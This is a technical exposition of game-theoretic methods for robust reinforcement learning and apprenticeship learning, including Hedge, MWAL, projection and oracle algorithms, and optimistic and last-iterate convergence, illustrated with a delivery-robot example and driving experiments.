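2. By the definition of the reward player's regret, this equals the average payoff during training, $\frac1T\sum_t\langle\mu_t,r_t\rangle$, minus $\text{Reg}^{r}_T/T$.
3. By the definition of the policy player's regret, the average payoff equals $\frac1T\max_\mu\sum_t\langle\mu,r_t\rangle$ minus $\text{Reg}^{\pi}_T/T$.
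4. The return is also linear in the reward, so $\frac1T\max_\mu\sum_t\langle\mu,r_t\rangle=\max_\mu\langle\mu,\bar r\rangle$.
5. The maximin policy earns at least $v$ under every reward in the class, and therefore also under their average $\bar r$. Hence $\max_\mu\langle\mu,\bar r\rangle\ge v$.

The proof does not use the minimax theorem. Freund and Schapire proved that theorem by working through the same chain of inequalities in the other direction. If the regrets per round can be made arbitrarily small, the max-min and min-max values must be equal.

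Steps 1 to 4 are all equalities, so they also give an exact formula for the duality gap, which is the sum of what each player could still gain by a best response. For the average strategies it is

$$\max_{\mu}\langle\mu,\bar r\rangle-\min_{r}\langle\bar\mu,r\rangle=\frac{\text{Reg}^{\pi}_T+\text{Reg}^{r}_T}{T},$$

a relation that Lazarsfeld, Piliouras and colleagues (2025), in *Optimism Without Regularization*, use to turn regret bounds into convergence rates. A trainer can compute the left-hand side after training by planning once against $\bar r$ and finding the worst reward for $\bar\mu$. The policy's worst-case return is then at most that far below $v$, even if nobody knows $v$.

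### What the proof assumes

Steps 1 and 4 require a payoff that is linear in each player's choice. The payoff is linear in occupancy measures and in rewards, but not in tables of action probabilities.

The guarantee also holds only for the average policy. To deploy it, the trainer can draw one of the $T$ policies at the start of each run, or average their occupancy measures and recover a single policy from the result. Syed and Schapire note that at least one of the $T$ policies must do as well as the average by itself. This is true under any given reward, but the policy may differ between rewards. For the delivery robot, it is the fast policy if the right reward is speed, and the careful policy if the right reward is safety.

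As before, the guarantee covers only rewards in the class and their weighted averages.

Finally, the sum of the two regrets must grow more slowly than $T$. Suppose a robot can be rewarded for speed or for safety. Driving fast earns 1 under speed and 0 under safety, driving carefully earns 0 and 1, and compromising earns 0.55 under both. The maximin policy is to compromise. Now let the reward player always pick the single reward under which the robot has earned least so far, a rule called follow the leader, while the policy player best-responds. The picks alternate between speed and safety, so the robot alternates between driving fast and driving carefully and never compromises. However long training lasts, the average policy guarantees only about 0.5. The reward player's regret per round stays near 0.5, because the robot earns 1 every round but would have averaged 0.5 against either reward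 held fixed. Hedge instead starts with equal weights on both rewards, and the best response to that mixture is to compromise.

As Zahavy and colleagues point out, a policy player that sees $r_t$ before it moves and plays a best response never has positive regret, because it earns at least as much in each round as any fixed policy would have. Only the reward player's regret then limits the result.

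### Hedge against a best-responding robot

In the delivery example with only the fast and careful policies, the maximin policy drives fast with probability $2/7$, or about 0.286, and guarantees $3/7$, or about 0.429. The table shows four separate runs in which the reward player runs Hedge over the two rewards with step size $\eta=\sqrt{2\ln 2/T}$ and the robot best-responds to each mixture.

| Rounds | Fast rounds | Share of fast rounds | Guaranteed return of the average policy | Shortfall from 3/7 | Bound on the shortfall |
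|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 0.400 | 0.360 | 0.069 | 0.372 |
| 100 | 31 | 0.310 | 0.414 | 0.015 | 0.118 |
| 1,000 | 291 | 0.291 | 0.425 | 0.003 | 0.037 |
| 10,000 | 2,875 | 0.2875 | 0.4275 | 0.001 | 0.012 |

The share of fast rounds approaches $2/7$ because of how Hedge updates its weights. A fast round gives the reward player a loss of 1 on speed and 0 on safety, so the logarithm of the ratio of the speed weight to the safety weight falls by $\eta$. A careful round gives losses of 0.2 and 0.6, so the logarithm rises by $0.4\eta$. The robot drives fast when the ratio is above $3/4$ and carefully when it is below, which keeps the ratio near $3/4$. Over many rounds the decreases must therefore balance the increases, which takes two fast rounds for every five careful ones.

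The small excess of fast rounds comes from the start. The initial equal weights put the ratio above the threshold, and in the longest run the steps are so small that the robot drives fast for the first 25 rounds. The last column shows Hedge's worst-case regret per round over all possible loss sequences, and this game is much easier than the worst case.

### The MWAL algorithm

Syed and Schapire's algorithm, Multiplicative Weights for Apprenticeship Learning (MWAL), follows the same procedure with an expert as the benchmark. It builds on the method in Freund and Schapire's *Adaptive Game Playing Using Multiplicative Weights* (1999). The reward in a state is a weighted average of $k$ known features, each between −1 and 1, so each pure strategy of the reward player is a single feature. The expected discounted total of feature $i$ is $F_\pi(i)$ under policy $\pi$ and $F_E(i)$ for the expert.

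1. Estimate $F_E(i)$ for every feature from $m$ demonstrations, and give every feature a weight of 1.
2. Divide the weights by their sum and use the result as the reward function for this round.
3. Find an optimal policy $\pi$ for that reward with any standard planning method.
4. Compute the feature totals $F_\pi(i)$ of that policy.
5. Give each feature the score $g_i=\big((1-\gamma)(F_\pi(i)-F_E(i))+2\big)/4$, which lies between 0 and 1, and multiply its weight by $\beta^{g_i}$, where $\beta=1/(1+\sqrt{2\ln k/T})$.
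6. Repeat steps 2 to 5 for $T$ rounds, then return the mixed policy that draws each of the $T$ policies with equal probability.

The features on which the policy most outperforms the expert lose the most weight, so the next reward function puts more emphasis on those where the policy lags. Planning and computing feature totals take the most computation, and the amount depends on the size of the decision process, not on the enormous number of deterministic policies.

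Syed and Schapire prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$, the return of the mixed policy is at least the expert's return plus $v-\epsilon$, where $v$ is the game value relative to the expert. The number of rounds must satisfy

$$T\;\ge\;\frac{9\ln k}{2\,(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2},\qquad \epsilon'\le\frac{\epsilon-\big(2\epsilon_F+\epsilon_P+2\epsilon_H+2\epsilon_R/(1-\gamma)\big)}{3}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon'=1$, this gives about 1,036 rounds for 10 features and 3,109 for 1,000, so a hundred times as many features require only three times as many rounds. Returns here are not multiplied by $1-\gamma$, so they range from −10 to 10, and $\epsilon'=1$ means a total error $\epsilon$ of at least 3. Reducing the error tenfold, to 0.3, would take 100 times as many rounds, or about 104,000 for 10 features.

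The number of demonstrations must be at least $2\ln(2k/\delta)/(\epsilon'(1-\gamma))^2$. With $\delta=0.05$ and the other values as before, that is about 1,200 for 10 features and 2,120 for 1,000 features. *Learning to Answer from Correct Demonstrations* adapts a similar method to models that learn from examples of correct answers. The number of examples needed there also grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidate rewards.

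The remaining errors do not shrink with more rounds. They come from computing the feature totals inexactly ($\epsilon_F$), planning imperfectly ($\epsilon_P$), cutting the demonstrations off after finitely many steps ($\epsilon_H$), and having a true reward that no weighting of the features reproduces ($\epsilon_R$). Truncation error is easy to reduce. With $\gamma=0.9$, demonstrations of 47 steps bring $\epsilon_H$ down to 0.1. An $\epsilon_R$ of 0.1 is more serious because it adds 2 to the total error. Planning error is harmless in a small simulator but hard to control when a neural network represents the policy.

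### Driving with good, bad and absent experts

In Syed and Schapire's driving simulator, a car moves through random traffic on a three-lane highway. The collision feature is 0 when the car is touching another car and ½ otherwise, and the off-road feature is 0 when it is on the grass and ½ otherwise. The speed feature is ½, ¾ or 1 for the three possible speeds. The table compares MWAL with the projection algorithm of Abbeel and Ng.

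| Driver | Speed | Collisions per second | Off-road events per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| Projection, from the fast expert | Fast | 1.1 | 0 |
| MWAL, from the fast expert | Fast | 0.5 | 0 |
| Bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| Projection, from the bad expert | Slow | 2.23 | 8.0 |
| MWAL, from the bad expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |
| MWAL, no expert | Medium | 0 | 0 |

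The projection algorithm reproduced every number, including the bad ones. The experiment is small, with three features and one figure per driver, but the differences are large and in the direction the theory predicts.

In the run without an expert, the algorithm sets the expert's feature totals to zero and so maximizes the worst-case return. The resulting policy drives as fast as possible without risking a collision. Syed and Schapire describe it as the best policy for the worst-case reward, but driving slowly without collisions would be just as good by that criterion, because the lowest feature is ½ at both slow and medium speed. MWAL still chose the faster policy, most likely because multiplicative weights never fall to zero, so speed always had some weight in the rewards it planned against.

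### The projection algorithm

Abbeel and Ng's method also alternates between choosing a reward and planning against it, and returns a mixed policy. But its reward player uses a geometric rule. The algorithm keeps a point $\bar F$ in the space of feature totals, which starts at the totals of an arbitrary policy.

1. Use the difference $F_E-\bar F$ as the weights of the reward function, so that the reward points from the agent's features toward the expert's.
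2. Find the optimal policy for this reward and compute its feature totals.
3. Draw the line from $\bar F$ to these totals, and move $\bar F$ to the point on the line that is closest to $F_E$.
4. Stop when the distance from $\bar F$ to $F_E$ is at most $\epsilon$.

Each new point is a weighted average of the totals of policies already found, so some mixture of those policies achieves it. As long as the distance exceeds $\epsilon$, each round shrinks it by at least a fixed factor. This leads to a bound on the number of rounds of order

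$$\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)^2\epsilon^2}\,\log\frac{k}{(1-\gamma)\epsilon}.$$

With $\gamma=0.9$ and $\epsilon=1$, going from 10 features to 1,000 multiplies this expression by 200 and the one for MWAL by 3. Both are upper bounds, and actual runs can be much shorter. Abbeel and Ng's driving experiments took 30 rounds with 15 features.

A more important difference is that matching the expert's features guarantees a return close to the expert's under every weighting of the features, so the agent can't do much better than the expert or much worse. One of Abbeel and Ng's demonstrators spent two minutes hitting as many cars as possible. The collision feature averaged 0.117 in the demonstration and 0.133 in the learned policy. Reproducing the collisions this closely is a success if the method aims to imitate, but not if it aims to be robust.

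Abbeel and Ng also suggest letting the designer test the policies the algorithm has found and pick an acceptable one. With $k$ features, there is always a set of at most $k+1$ policies that suffices. By testing them, the designer can identify which single policy is good under the true reward, which the theorem does not identify.

### Oracle methods

Hedge adjusts its weights a little in each round, whereas the single oracle algorithm of McMahan and colleagues solves a series of small games exactly. The algorithm keeps a list of policies. In each iteration, it computes the reward player's best mixture against that list with a small linear program, finds the best response to the mixture by ordinary planning, and adds this policy to the list. It stops when the best response is already on the list.

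In the delivery robot example, the algorithm needs only three calls to the planner. The best response to equal weights is to drive fast. With only that policy on the list, the reward player puts all its weight on safety, and the best response is to drive carefully. With both policies on the list, the linear program returns weights of $3/7$ and $4/7$ for the rewards and a probability of exactly $2/7$ for driving fast. The third call finds nothing better, so the algorithm stops, while Hedge was still slightly off after 10,000 rounds.

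The double oracle algorithm keeps a second list for the reward player and adds a best response for each side in every round. This helps when there are too many possible rewards to store. For example, placing two sensors among 100 possible locations gives 4,950 cost vectors. A commercial solver took almost two and a half hours on the hidden-sensor problem with 92 placements, while the double oracle took 18.3 seconds and 30 rounds. The double oracle also solved a grid of 269 by 226 cells with 32 placements in 41 seconds. McMahan and colleagues did not try the full linear program on that grid. Both oracle methods produce upper and lower bounds on the game value as they run, so a user can stop early and know how large the error could be.

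Neither method has a useful bound on the number of rounds. Both must stop eventually because the number of deterministic policies is finite, but that number is astronomical. *Exponential Lower Bounds on the Double Oracle Algorithm in Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2024) shows that the double oracle can take that long. In one of the paper's games, both players name a number below $2^k$, and the larger number wins. Beating the opponent by exactly 1 scores 2, and any other win scores 1. In equilibrium, both players name the largest number. But when the lists contain only numbers up to some $M$, the best response is never above $M+1$, so the largest number in the lists grows by at most 1 each round.

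If players enter their numbers one binary digit at a time without seeing each other's digits, the game needs only about $k$ states, but the expected number of rounds from a random start grows in proportion to $2^k$, which is on the order of a million for $k=20$. A player using Hedge with $2^{20}$ options and payoffs between 0 and 1 needs only about 2,770 rounds to bring its regret per round below 0.1, but it must update about a million weights each round.

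These lower bounds do not apply to the single oracle. Their constructions also give both players exponentially many strategies, whereas here the policy player faces a short list of rewards. For games in which players see the full state, Zhang and Sandholm prove that finding an exact equilibrium can take exponentially many rounds however ties between best responses are broken, but their bounds for approximate equilibria require ties to be broken in the worst possible way. They report that in practice the double oracle and its variants often need only tens or hundreds of rounds, even in games too large to enumerate. The oracle methods are therefore a good choice for a moderate problem that one can solve and check, while Hedge is safer when a run has to finish within a fixed number of rounds.

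### One template for many algorithms

Zahavy and colleagues show that MWAL and the projection algorithm are two cases of one scheme for minimizing any convex function of the agent's occupancy measure. The negative of the worst-case return is such a function, because it is a maximum of linear functions. Others include the distance to an expert's occupancy measure and the negative entropy of the states visited, which an agent minimizes to explore widely.

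Fenchel duality, a standard tool of convex analysis, turns each of these problems into a game in which one player produces rewards and the other maximizes them. The scheme uses one online algorithm for each player and returns the average occupancy measure. The argument above shows that this measure's distance from the optimum is at most the sum of the two average regrets.

In this scheme, MWAL pairs multiplicative weights with a best response, and the projection algorithm pairs follow the leader with a best response. The second pairing is the Frank–Wolfe algorithm, a classical method for minimizing a smooth convex function. Follow the leader failed in the example with the compromise because the leader kept jumping from one reward to the other. The projection algorithm avoids this because its objective is the squared distance to the expert. The gradient of this objective changes gradually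 as the average moves, so the reward changes gradually too.

The step to replace in this template is the best response, which requires solving a full reinforcement learning problem in every round. When the agent has to learn by trial and error, this can mean exploring every path through the environment to find a single reward, as *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (2025) notes. But the theorem requires only low regret over the whole run, so a small policy improvement in each round can be enough.

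### Two learners at once

In *Online Apprenticeship Learning*, Shani, Zahavy and Mannor (2021) built an algorithm on this idea. Both of its players use mirror descent, a family of online algorithms that includes Hedge. In each round, these algorithms move a limited distance in the direction that would have reduced the latest loss. Shani, Zahavy and Mannor's algorithm uses costs instead of rewards, and its class contains every cost function with values between 0 and 1. Each of the $K$ rounds is one attempt at the task, which lasts $H$ steps.

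After attempt $j$, the policy player multiplies the probability of each action by $e^{-\eta Q_j(s,a)}$ and normalizes, where $Q_j(s,a)$ is an estimate of the total cost that follows action $a$ in state $s$. This update runs Hedge separately in every state and does not require solving a planning problem to completion. The cost player raises the cost of each state-action pair that the agent visits more often than the expert, lowers the cost of those it visits less often, and clips the result to the range from 0 to 1.

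The proof follows the five steps above, with one extra term because the expert's true occupancy measure $\mu_E$ is unknown and the algorithm has only an estimate $\hat\mu_E$ from $N$ demonstrations. Under the worst cost in the class, the agent's total excess cost over the expert is at most

$$\text{Reg}^{\pi}_K+\text{Reg}^{c}_K+2K\max_{c}\big|\langle c,\mu_E-\hat\mu_E\rangle\big|.$$

With $S$ states and $A$ actions, Shani and colleagues bound this total by a quantity of order

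$$\sqrt{H^4S^2AK}+K\sqrt{H^3SA/N},$$

up to logarithmic factors. Divided by $K$, the first term goes to zero and the second stays put. More training therefore cannot make up for too few demonstrations. Halving the second term takes four times as many of them, and the total grows like $\sqrt K$ only if $N$ grows in proportion to $K$.

Shani and colleagues also tested a neural network version on simulated robots that learned to move by imitating 10 expert demonstrations. It outperformed generative adversarial imitation learning, a popular method that trains a network to distinguish the agent's behavior from the expert's. Costs that were linear in the state's features worked almost as well as costs from a neural network, even though nothing guaranteed that a linear function could represent the true cost. The theorem does not cover these experiments because replacing tables with networks violates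 several of its assumptions.

Small policy updates can also reduce the data needed. Zahavy and colleagues compare the two kinds of policy player when the environment is unknown and the reward player's average regret falls as $1/\sqrt K$. To come within $\epsilon$ of the optimum, a player that computes an approximate best response in every round needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^4$ environment steps, while one that makes a single update per round needs on the order of $1/\epsilon^2$. The comparison assumes that the reward player knows the agent's occupancy measure exactly, but in practice estimating it also takes data. The same reduction works when the aim is to recover a reward function rather than a policy. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bounds the error of a learned reward by the two players' regrets, and shows that simple gradient steps give the reward player regret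 of order $\sqrt K$.

### Faster averages through optimism

With regrets of order $\sqrt T$, the error in the guarantee shrinks as $1/\sqrt T$, so each additional decimal digit of accuracy requires 100 times as many rounds. No algorithm can improve on this rate against an arbitrary opponent. In training, however, the trainer runs both players, so neither player's algorithm has to handle an arbitrary opponent.

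Optimistic Hedge exploits this by counting the latest loss twice:

$$q_t(j)\;\propto\;\exp\Big(-\eta\Big(\sum_{s=1}^{t-1}\ell_s(j)+\ell_{t-1}(j)\Big)\Big).$$

The extra $\ell_{t-1}$ is a guess that the next loss will resemble the last one. The regret bound then depends on how much the losses change from round to round, not on how large they are. A player's losses change only if its opponent's strategy does, and when both players use the algorithm with a suitable fixed step size, both strategies change slowly. Each player's bound also has a negative term that grows with the changes in that player's own strategy, and this term cancels what those changes add to the other player's bound. The sum of the two regrets therefore stays below a constant however long the game lasts, and the duality gap of the average strategies shrinks as $1/T$.

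Rakhlin and Sridharan (2013) show that when payoffs lie between −1 and 1 and the players have $m$ and $n$ options, the sum of their regrets is at most $2(\ln m+\ln n)+1$. Tsuchiya (2025), in *Tight Regret Upper and Lower Bounds for Optimistic Hedge in Two-Player*, proves that the leading term of this bound is exactly right for optimistic Hedge. When each player knows how many options the other has, Tsuchiya improves the order of the bound to $\sqrt{\ln m\,\ln n}$. This helps most when one player has far more options than the other, as when one chooses from a huge set of policies and the other from a short list of rewards.

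If both players have 1,000 options, the bound for optimistic Hedge guarantees a duality gap of at most 0.01 after about 2,900 rounds, whereas the standard bound for two ordinary Hedge players guarantees this only after about 2.2 million.

Lazarsfeld and colleagues extend the constant regret bound to an optimistic version of fictitious play, a method with no step size in which each player best-responds to the opponent's whole history. Their proof covers games with two options per player and a unique equilibrium that mixes both, and in their experiments regret also stayed constant in games with 15 options per player. Soleymani and Piliouras (2026), in *Multiplicative Optimism for Constant Regret in Games*, obtain constant regret for every player in games that need not be zero-sum. A safeguard on the step size keeps their method's regret at order $\sqrt{T\log d}$, with $d$ options, if the opponent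 is adversarial.

The $1/T$ rate requires predictable losses. In the run of Hedge against the delivery robot, the best response kept jumping between fast and careful, so the latest loss was often a poor predictor of the next one, and the cancellation argument does not apply. Noise also makes losses harder to predict. If the trainer estimates returns from a few simulated episodes, the estimates differ from round to round even when neither player changes strategy, and those differences alone can make the regret bound grow with $T$. The $1/T$ rate is realistic when the environment is known and both players take small, exact steps, but the slower $1/\sqrt T$ rate is the safer expectation for agents that learn from samples.

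## Why the average policy is robust when the last one may not be

In the longest run of Hedge against the delivery robot, the average of the 10,000 policies guaranteed a return of 0.4275, just below the best possible $3/7$. The average blends fast and careful driving, and only a blend of the two does well under both rewards. Each single policy in the run was a best response that either drove fast, which guarantees 0, or drove carefully, which guarantees 0.2.

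Longer training would not have improved the last policy. Even against the reward player's exact equilibrium mixture, the planner returns one of these two pure policies. If the maximin policy must be mixed, it can never be the last policy of a player that only plays deterministic best responses.

### What the designers can deploy

Syed and Schapire note that one policy in the mixture meets the guarantee by itself, but designers who want a single policy would have to know the true reward to tell which one. They could instead keep the policy with the best worst-case return, but in the delivery example that return is only 0.2. With ten rewards and ten specialists, where each specialist earns 1 under its own reward and 0 under the others, an even mixture guarantees 0.1 and each specialist alone guarantees 0.

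Drawing a policy at random before each run preserves the guarantee, but only in expectation. If safety is the right reward, about two runs in seven earn nothing. A company that draws separately for each of a thousand robots can expect about 286 to drive fast, but if it draws once and installs that policy on all of them, there is a 2 in 7 chance that the whole fleet earns nothing.

The designers can also deploy the stationary policy $\bar\pi$ that has the averaged occupancy measure. In the tabular case, it has the same expected return as the random draw under every reward, and its return can vary less between runs.

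| Deployed policy | Mean return | Standard deviation between runs |
|---|---|---|
| Always fast | 0 | 0 |
| Always careful | 0.60 | 0 |
| Fast or careful, drawn once per run | 0.43 | 0.27 |
| Stationary policy with the averaged occupancy | 0.43 | 0.06 |

The stationary policy mixes within each run, so good and bad steps partly cancel. This advantage disappears if the fast and careful routes split at the first step and never meet again, because the robot then randomizes only once.

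Fiegel, Menard and colleagues (2025), in *The Harder Path*, point out that it is unclear how to average policies represented by neural networks. Averaging the networks' parameters does not average the policies' occupancy measures. Keeping every checkpoint and drawing one at random for each run would work, but Liu, Oikonomou and colleagues (2026), in *COMAL*, note that this is inefficient to store and deploy, and that practitioners rarely do it with language models.

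Distilling the mixture into a single network is a compromise. The trainer runs policies drawn from the mixture, records which action they take in each state, and trains the network to predict the action from the state. With enough data, a flexible enough network and the right discount weights on the steps, the predictions approach $\bar\pi$. But small errors add up over a run. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the network misplaces 1 percent of the action probability on average, the return can change by up to $0.01/(1-\gamma)$. For a discount factor of 0.9, that is 0.1, or almost a quarter of the robot's guarantee.

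These drawbacks are the practical reason to want a robust last policy. To get one, the policy player must at least update in small steps, as the reward player does, instead of playing best responses.

### Why Hedge spirals outward

Suppose both players run Hedge, and the robot keeps a weight on driving fast and another on driving carefully. When it mostly drives fast, the reward player shifts weight to safety. Driving carefully then pays better, so the robot slows down, and the reward player shifts back to speed. The strategies circle the equilibrium and move slightly farther from it each time around.

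A short calculation shows why. Let $U$ be the matrix of returns, $p_t$ and $q_t$ the two players' mixtures in round $t$, and $(p^*,q^*)$ an equilibrium in which both players use all their options. Measure the distance to it by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ:

$$D_t=\sum_i p^*(i)\ln\frac{p^*(i)}{p_t(i)}+\sum_j q^*(j)\ln\frac{q^*(j)}{q_t(j)}.$$

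1. Inserting the Hedge updates into $D_{t+1}-D_t$ gives two terms that are linear in the returns, $-\eta\,p^{*\top}Uq_t$ and $+\eta\,p_t^\top Uq^*$, and two logarithms that come from normalizing the weights.
2. The linear terms cancel. At such an equilibrium each player's mixture makes all the opponent's options equally good, so both products equal the game value $v$.
3. The logarithms are $\ln\sum_i p_t(i)e^{\eta(Uq_t)_i}$ and $\ln\sum_j q_t(j)e^{-\eta(U^\top p_t)_j}$. By Jensen's inequality they are at least $\eta\,p_t^\top Uq_t$ and $-\eta\,p_t^\top Uq_t$, so their sum is never negative.

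The distance therefore never shrinks. For small steps it grows by about $\tfrac12\eta^2V_t$ per round, where $V_t$ is the variance of the returns across the robot's options under $p_t$ plus the variance across the rewards under $q_t$. In the delivery example with $\eta=0.1$, one loop close to the equilibrium takes about 200 rounds and ends about 10 percent farther from it than it began.

The growth comes from the finite size of the steps. With infinitely small steps, the strategies in matching pennies, a two-by-two game, stay on closed curves, as *A stochastic variant of replicator dynamics in zero-sum games* (2023) shows. With finite steps, Hedge ends up near the boundary, where a player puts almost all its weight on some of its options. *Chaos, Extremism and Optimism* (2020) extends earlier results of this kind to almost all zero-sum games. *Stochastic Multiplicative Weights Updates in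 Zero-Sum Games* (2021) shows that players still tend to move away from a fully mixed equilibrium when they update on sampled actions rather than on full mixtures. Once they leave a region around the equilibrium, their expected return time is infinite.

None of this contradicts the regret bounds, which concern only sums over rounds. *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex* (Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras, 2021) proves that, in games that need not be zero-sum, the continuous-time version of Hedge can imitate almost any smooth dynamical system. The paper uses no-regret players to reproduce the Lorenz attractor, the textbook example of chaos.

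### Three updates that damp the cycle

Hedge drifts outward because each player reacts to where its opponent was, not to where it is going. Optimistic Hedge, which counts the latest result twice, corrects for this by extrapolating. Written as a step from one round to the next, the policy player's update is

$$p_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;p_t(i)\,\exp\!\big(\eta\,[\,2(Uq_t)_i-(Uq_{t-1})_i\,]\big).$$

The bracket is the latest return plus its change since the round before. Near the equilibrium of the delivery game, with the same step size of 0.1, each circle now ends about 9 percent closer in. Optimistic gradient descent applies the same idea to ordinary gradient steps. A player with loss vector $\ell_t$ keeps an auxiliary point $\hat x$ and computes

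$$\hat x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_t-\eta\,\ell_t),\qquad x_{t+1}=\Pi(\hat x_{t+1}-\eta\,\ell_t),$$

where $\Pi$ moves a point to the nearest valid strategy.

Extragradient methods replace the extrapolation with a trial step. Both players first compute where they would go, and then update from their original positions against the opponent's trial strategy:

$$\hat p_t(i)\propto p_{t-1}(i)\,e^{\xi(Uq_{t-1})_i},\qquad p_t(i)\propto p_{t-1}(i)\,e^{\eta(U\hat q_t)_i}.$$

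Here $\hat q_t$ is the reward player's own trial step. With $\xi=\eta=0.1$, the delivery game again contracts by about 9 percent per circle, but each round needs two evaluations of the returns. Lei, Nagarajan and colleagues (2020) point out in *Last iterate convergence in no-regret learning* that the method leaves the online learning framework because it uses information beyond the history of play. This would be a problem against a real opponent, but a trainer who runs both sides can compute the trial step.

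Fasoulakis, Markakis and colleagues (2026), in *Improved Last-iterate Convergence Properties for the FLBR-MWU Dynamics*, combine a large trial step $\xi$ with a small update $\eta$. They prove that the duality gap shrinks geometrically, at a rate that depends on the game, and they assume a unique equilibrium to prove convergence to the exact solution. They also prove that the method lacks the no-regret property, so the theorem that low regret makes the average policy robust doesn't apply, and the method's guarantee covers only the last iterate.

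The third remedy, regularization, pulls each player toward a reference strategy. For the policy player, with a pull of strength $\tau$, the update becomes

$$p_{t+1}(i)\;\propto\;p_t(i)^{1-\eta\tau}\;p_{\text{ref}}(i)^{\eta\tau}\;e^{\eta(Uq_t)_i}.$$

The pull stops the cycling if the steps are small enough, but it also moves the equilibrium. With $\tau=0.1$ and even mixtures as references, the delivery robot settles on driving fast with probability 0.322 and guarantees 0.407 instead of $3/7 \approx 0.429$. The trainer can reduce this shift by using a smaller $\tau$, which slows convergence, or by keeping $\tau$ and making the new solution the next reference. Updating the references once raises the robot's guarantee to 0.420, a second update raises it to 0.424, and further updates bring it as close to $3/7$ as desired.

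### How fast the last iterate converges

*Last-Iterate Convergence of Optimistic Multiplicative Weight Update* (Orabona, 2026) traces the optimistic gradient method back to Popov, who proved in 1980 that its last iterate converges. Popov's theorem covers closed convex strategy sets and smooth payoffs that are concave for the maximizing player and convex for the minimizing one. It requires a step size below $1/(3L)$, where $L$ bounds how fast the gradients change.

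The reward-selection game meets these conditions if the reward class is convex and compact. A trainer who knows the transition probabilities can therefore run the method directly on occupancy measures, and the last policy will converge to a maximin policy. Each round requires a projection onto the polytope of occupancy measures. Most of the later theorems concern matrix games with one weight per pure strategy, and the policy player has far too many pure strategies for this in all but tiny environments.

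*Last-Iterate Convergence* (Daskalakis and Panageas, 2018) proves that the last iterate of optimistic Hedge converges in zero-sum matrix games with a unique equilibrium. If both players start by mixing evenly over their actions, the KL divergence to the equilibrium falls every round until their strategies are close to it. From there, the update is a contraction, meaning it brings nearby strategies closer together. The proof gives neither a convergence rate nor a threshold for how small the step size must be.

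Daskalakis and Panageas defend the uniqueness assumption by noting that a game with randomly drawn payoffs has a unique equilibrium with probability one. But designers do not draw rewards at random, and a single reward under which every policy does badly can leave many maximin policies tied. Orabona's 2026 proof removes the assumption and extends the result to smooth convex-concave payoffs. Its key lemma, which ChatGPT 5.5 helped to find, shows that the strategies cannot stall at a boundary point that is not an equilibrium.

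*Linear Last-iterate Convergence in Constrained Saddle-point Optimization* (2020) gave a first convergence rate for the last iterate. The rate is linear, meaning that the error shrinks by a constant factor each round, but the factor depends on the game and can be arbitrarily close to 1. Many researchers expected a better analysis to remove this dependence, as had already happened for the optimistic gradient method, whose duality gap falls as $1/\sqrt T$ in every game of a given size.

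Cai, Kroer and colleagues (2024), in *Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms*, showed that no analysis can. Their counterexample has only two options per player. Written as a reward-selection game, with a small positive number $\delta$, it looks like this:

| | Reward A | Reward B |
|---|---|---|
| Risky policy | $0.5+\delta$ | 0 |
| Safe policy | 0.5 | 1 |

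The risky policy is slightly better under A and useless under B. In equilibrium, the policy player chooses the risky policy a little less than half the time, and the reward player picks A with probability $1/(1+\delta)$, close to 1. Optimistic Hedge goes through three stages when started from even mixtures.

1. The safe policy earns more against an even mixture of rewards, so the policy player moves toward it. Reward A then hurts more than B, and the reward player moves almost entirely to A.
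2. Under A the risky policy is better by only $\delta$, so the policy player drifts back very slowly and takes on the order of $1/\delta$ rounds to reach its equilibrium mixture. During all this time A remains the more damaging reward, and its cumulative lead over B grows.
3. The policy player passes its equilibrium mixture, and B is now the more damaging reward. But the reward player's weights depend on the whole history, and it takes on the order of $1/\delta$ further rounds to erase A's lead. Meanwhile the robot keeps shifting toward the risky policy.

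The duality gap at the end of the third stage is above a fixed constant, however small $\delta$ is. So for any number of rounds $T$, there is a game in which the last iterate is far from equilibrium after at least $T$ rounds. In a simulation with $\delta=0.01$, the weight on A came within $e^{-50}$ of 1, and Cai and colleagues had to compute with 1,000 digits of precision.

"Fast Last-Iterate Convergence of Learning in Games Requires Forgetful Algorithms" attributes the failure to a lack of forgetting. The optimistic gradient method converges quickly in the same game because its projection stops at the boundary and discards how much farther the losses would have pushed the strategy. Several other algorithms that choose strategies from cumulative losses fail in the same way. The effect may also explain why, in poker programs, a variant of regret matching that resets negative totals to zero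 works far better than the original, despite similar regret bounds.

This example should worry trainers because it is plausible. Reward B rarely matters, but when it does, it matters a great deal. When the robot begins to neglect it, the reward player has almost stopped proposing it. The regret bounds still guarantee that the average policy is robust.

### Where the slowness comes from

Lazarsfeld, Barakat and colleagues (2026), in *When and Why is Optimistic Multiplicative Weights Slow?*, explain the slowness with the same variance $V_t$ that drives ordinary Hedge outward. For optimistic Hedge with a small enough constant step size, in games with an equilibrium that uses every option, they prove that

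$$-\tfrac54\,\eta^2V_t\;\le\;D_{t+1}-D_t\;\le\;-\tfrac1{20}\,\eta^2V_t.$$

The distance now falls in every round, but the variance limits how fast. A player that puts 99.99 percent of its weight on one option has almost no variance across its options. If both players do this, their strategies barely move toward equilibrium, even when they are far from it.

From this bound, Lazarsfeld and colleagues derive a sharper linear rate than the one from 2020 and show that its dependence on the game cannot be improved. The rate depends mainly on the smallest probability in the equilibrium, again called $\delta$. In the worst case, the number of rounds grows like $e^{1/\delta}$, which is about 22,000 for $\delta=0.1$ and about 485 million for $\delta=0.05$.

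In games with two options per player and even starting mixtures, the best of the first $T$ iterates has a duality gap of order $\sqrt{\log T/T}$, whatever the game. Designers who save every checkpoint can find the best one by computing the gap for each, which requires planning against that round's reward mixture. In some games all $T$ iterates stay far from the equilibrium strategies, but a small duality gap is enough for a good worst-case return.

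It is less clear how far the analysis carries over to training agents. The linear rate requires a unique equilibrium that uses every pure strategy. But when a matrix game has a unique equilibrium, both players use the same number of pure strategies in it, so a game with a trillion policies and ten rewards cannot have one that uses them all.

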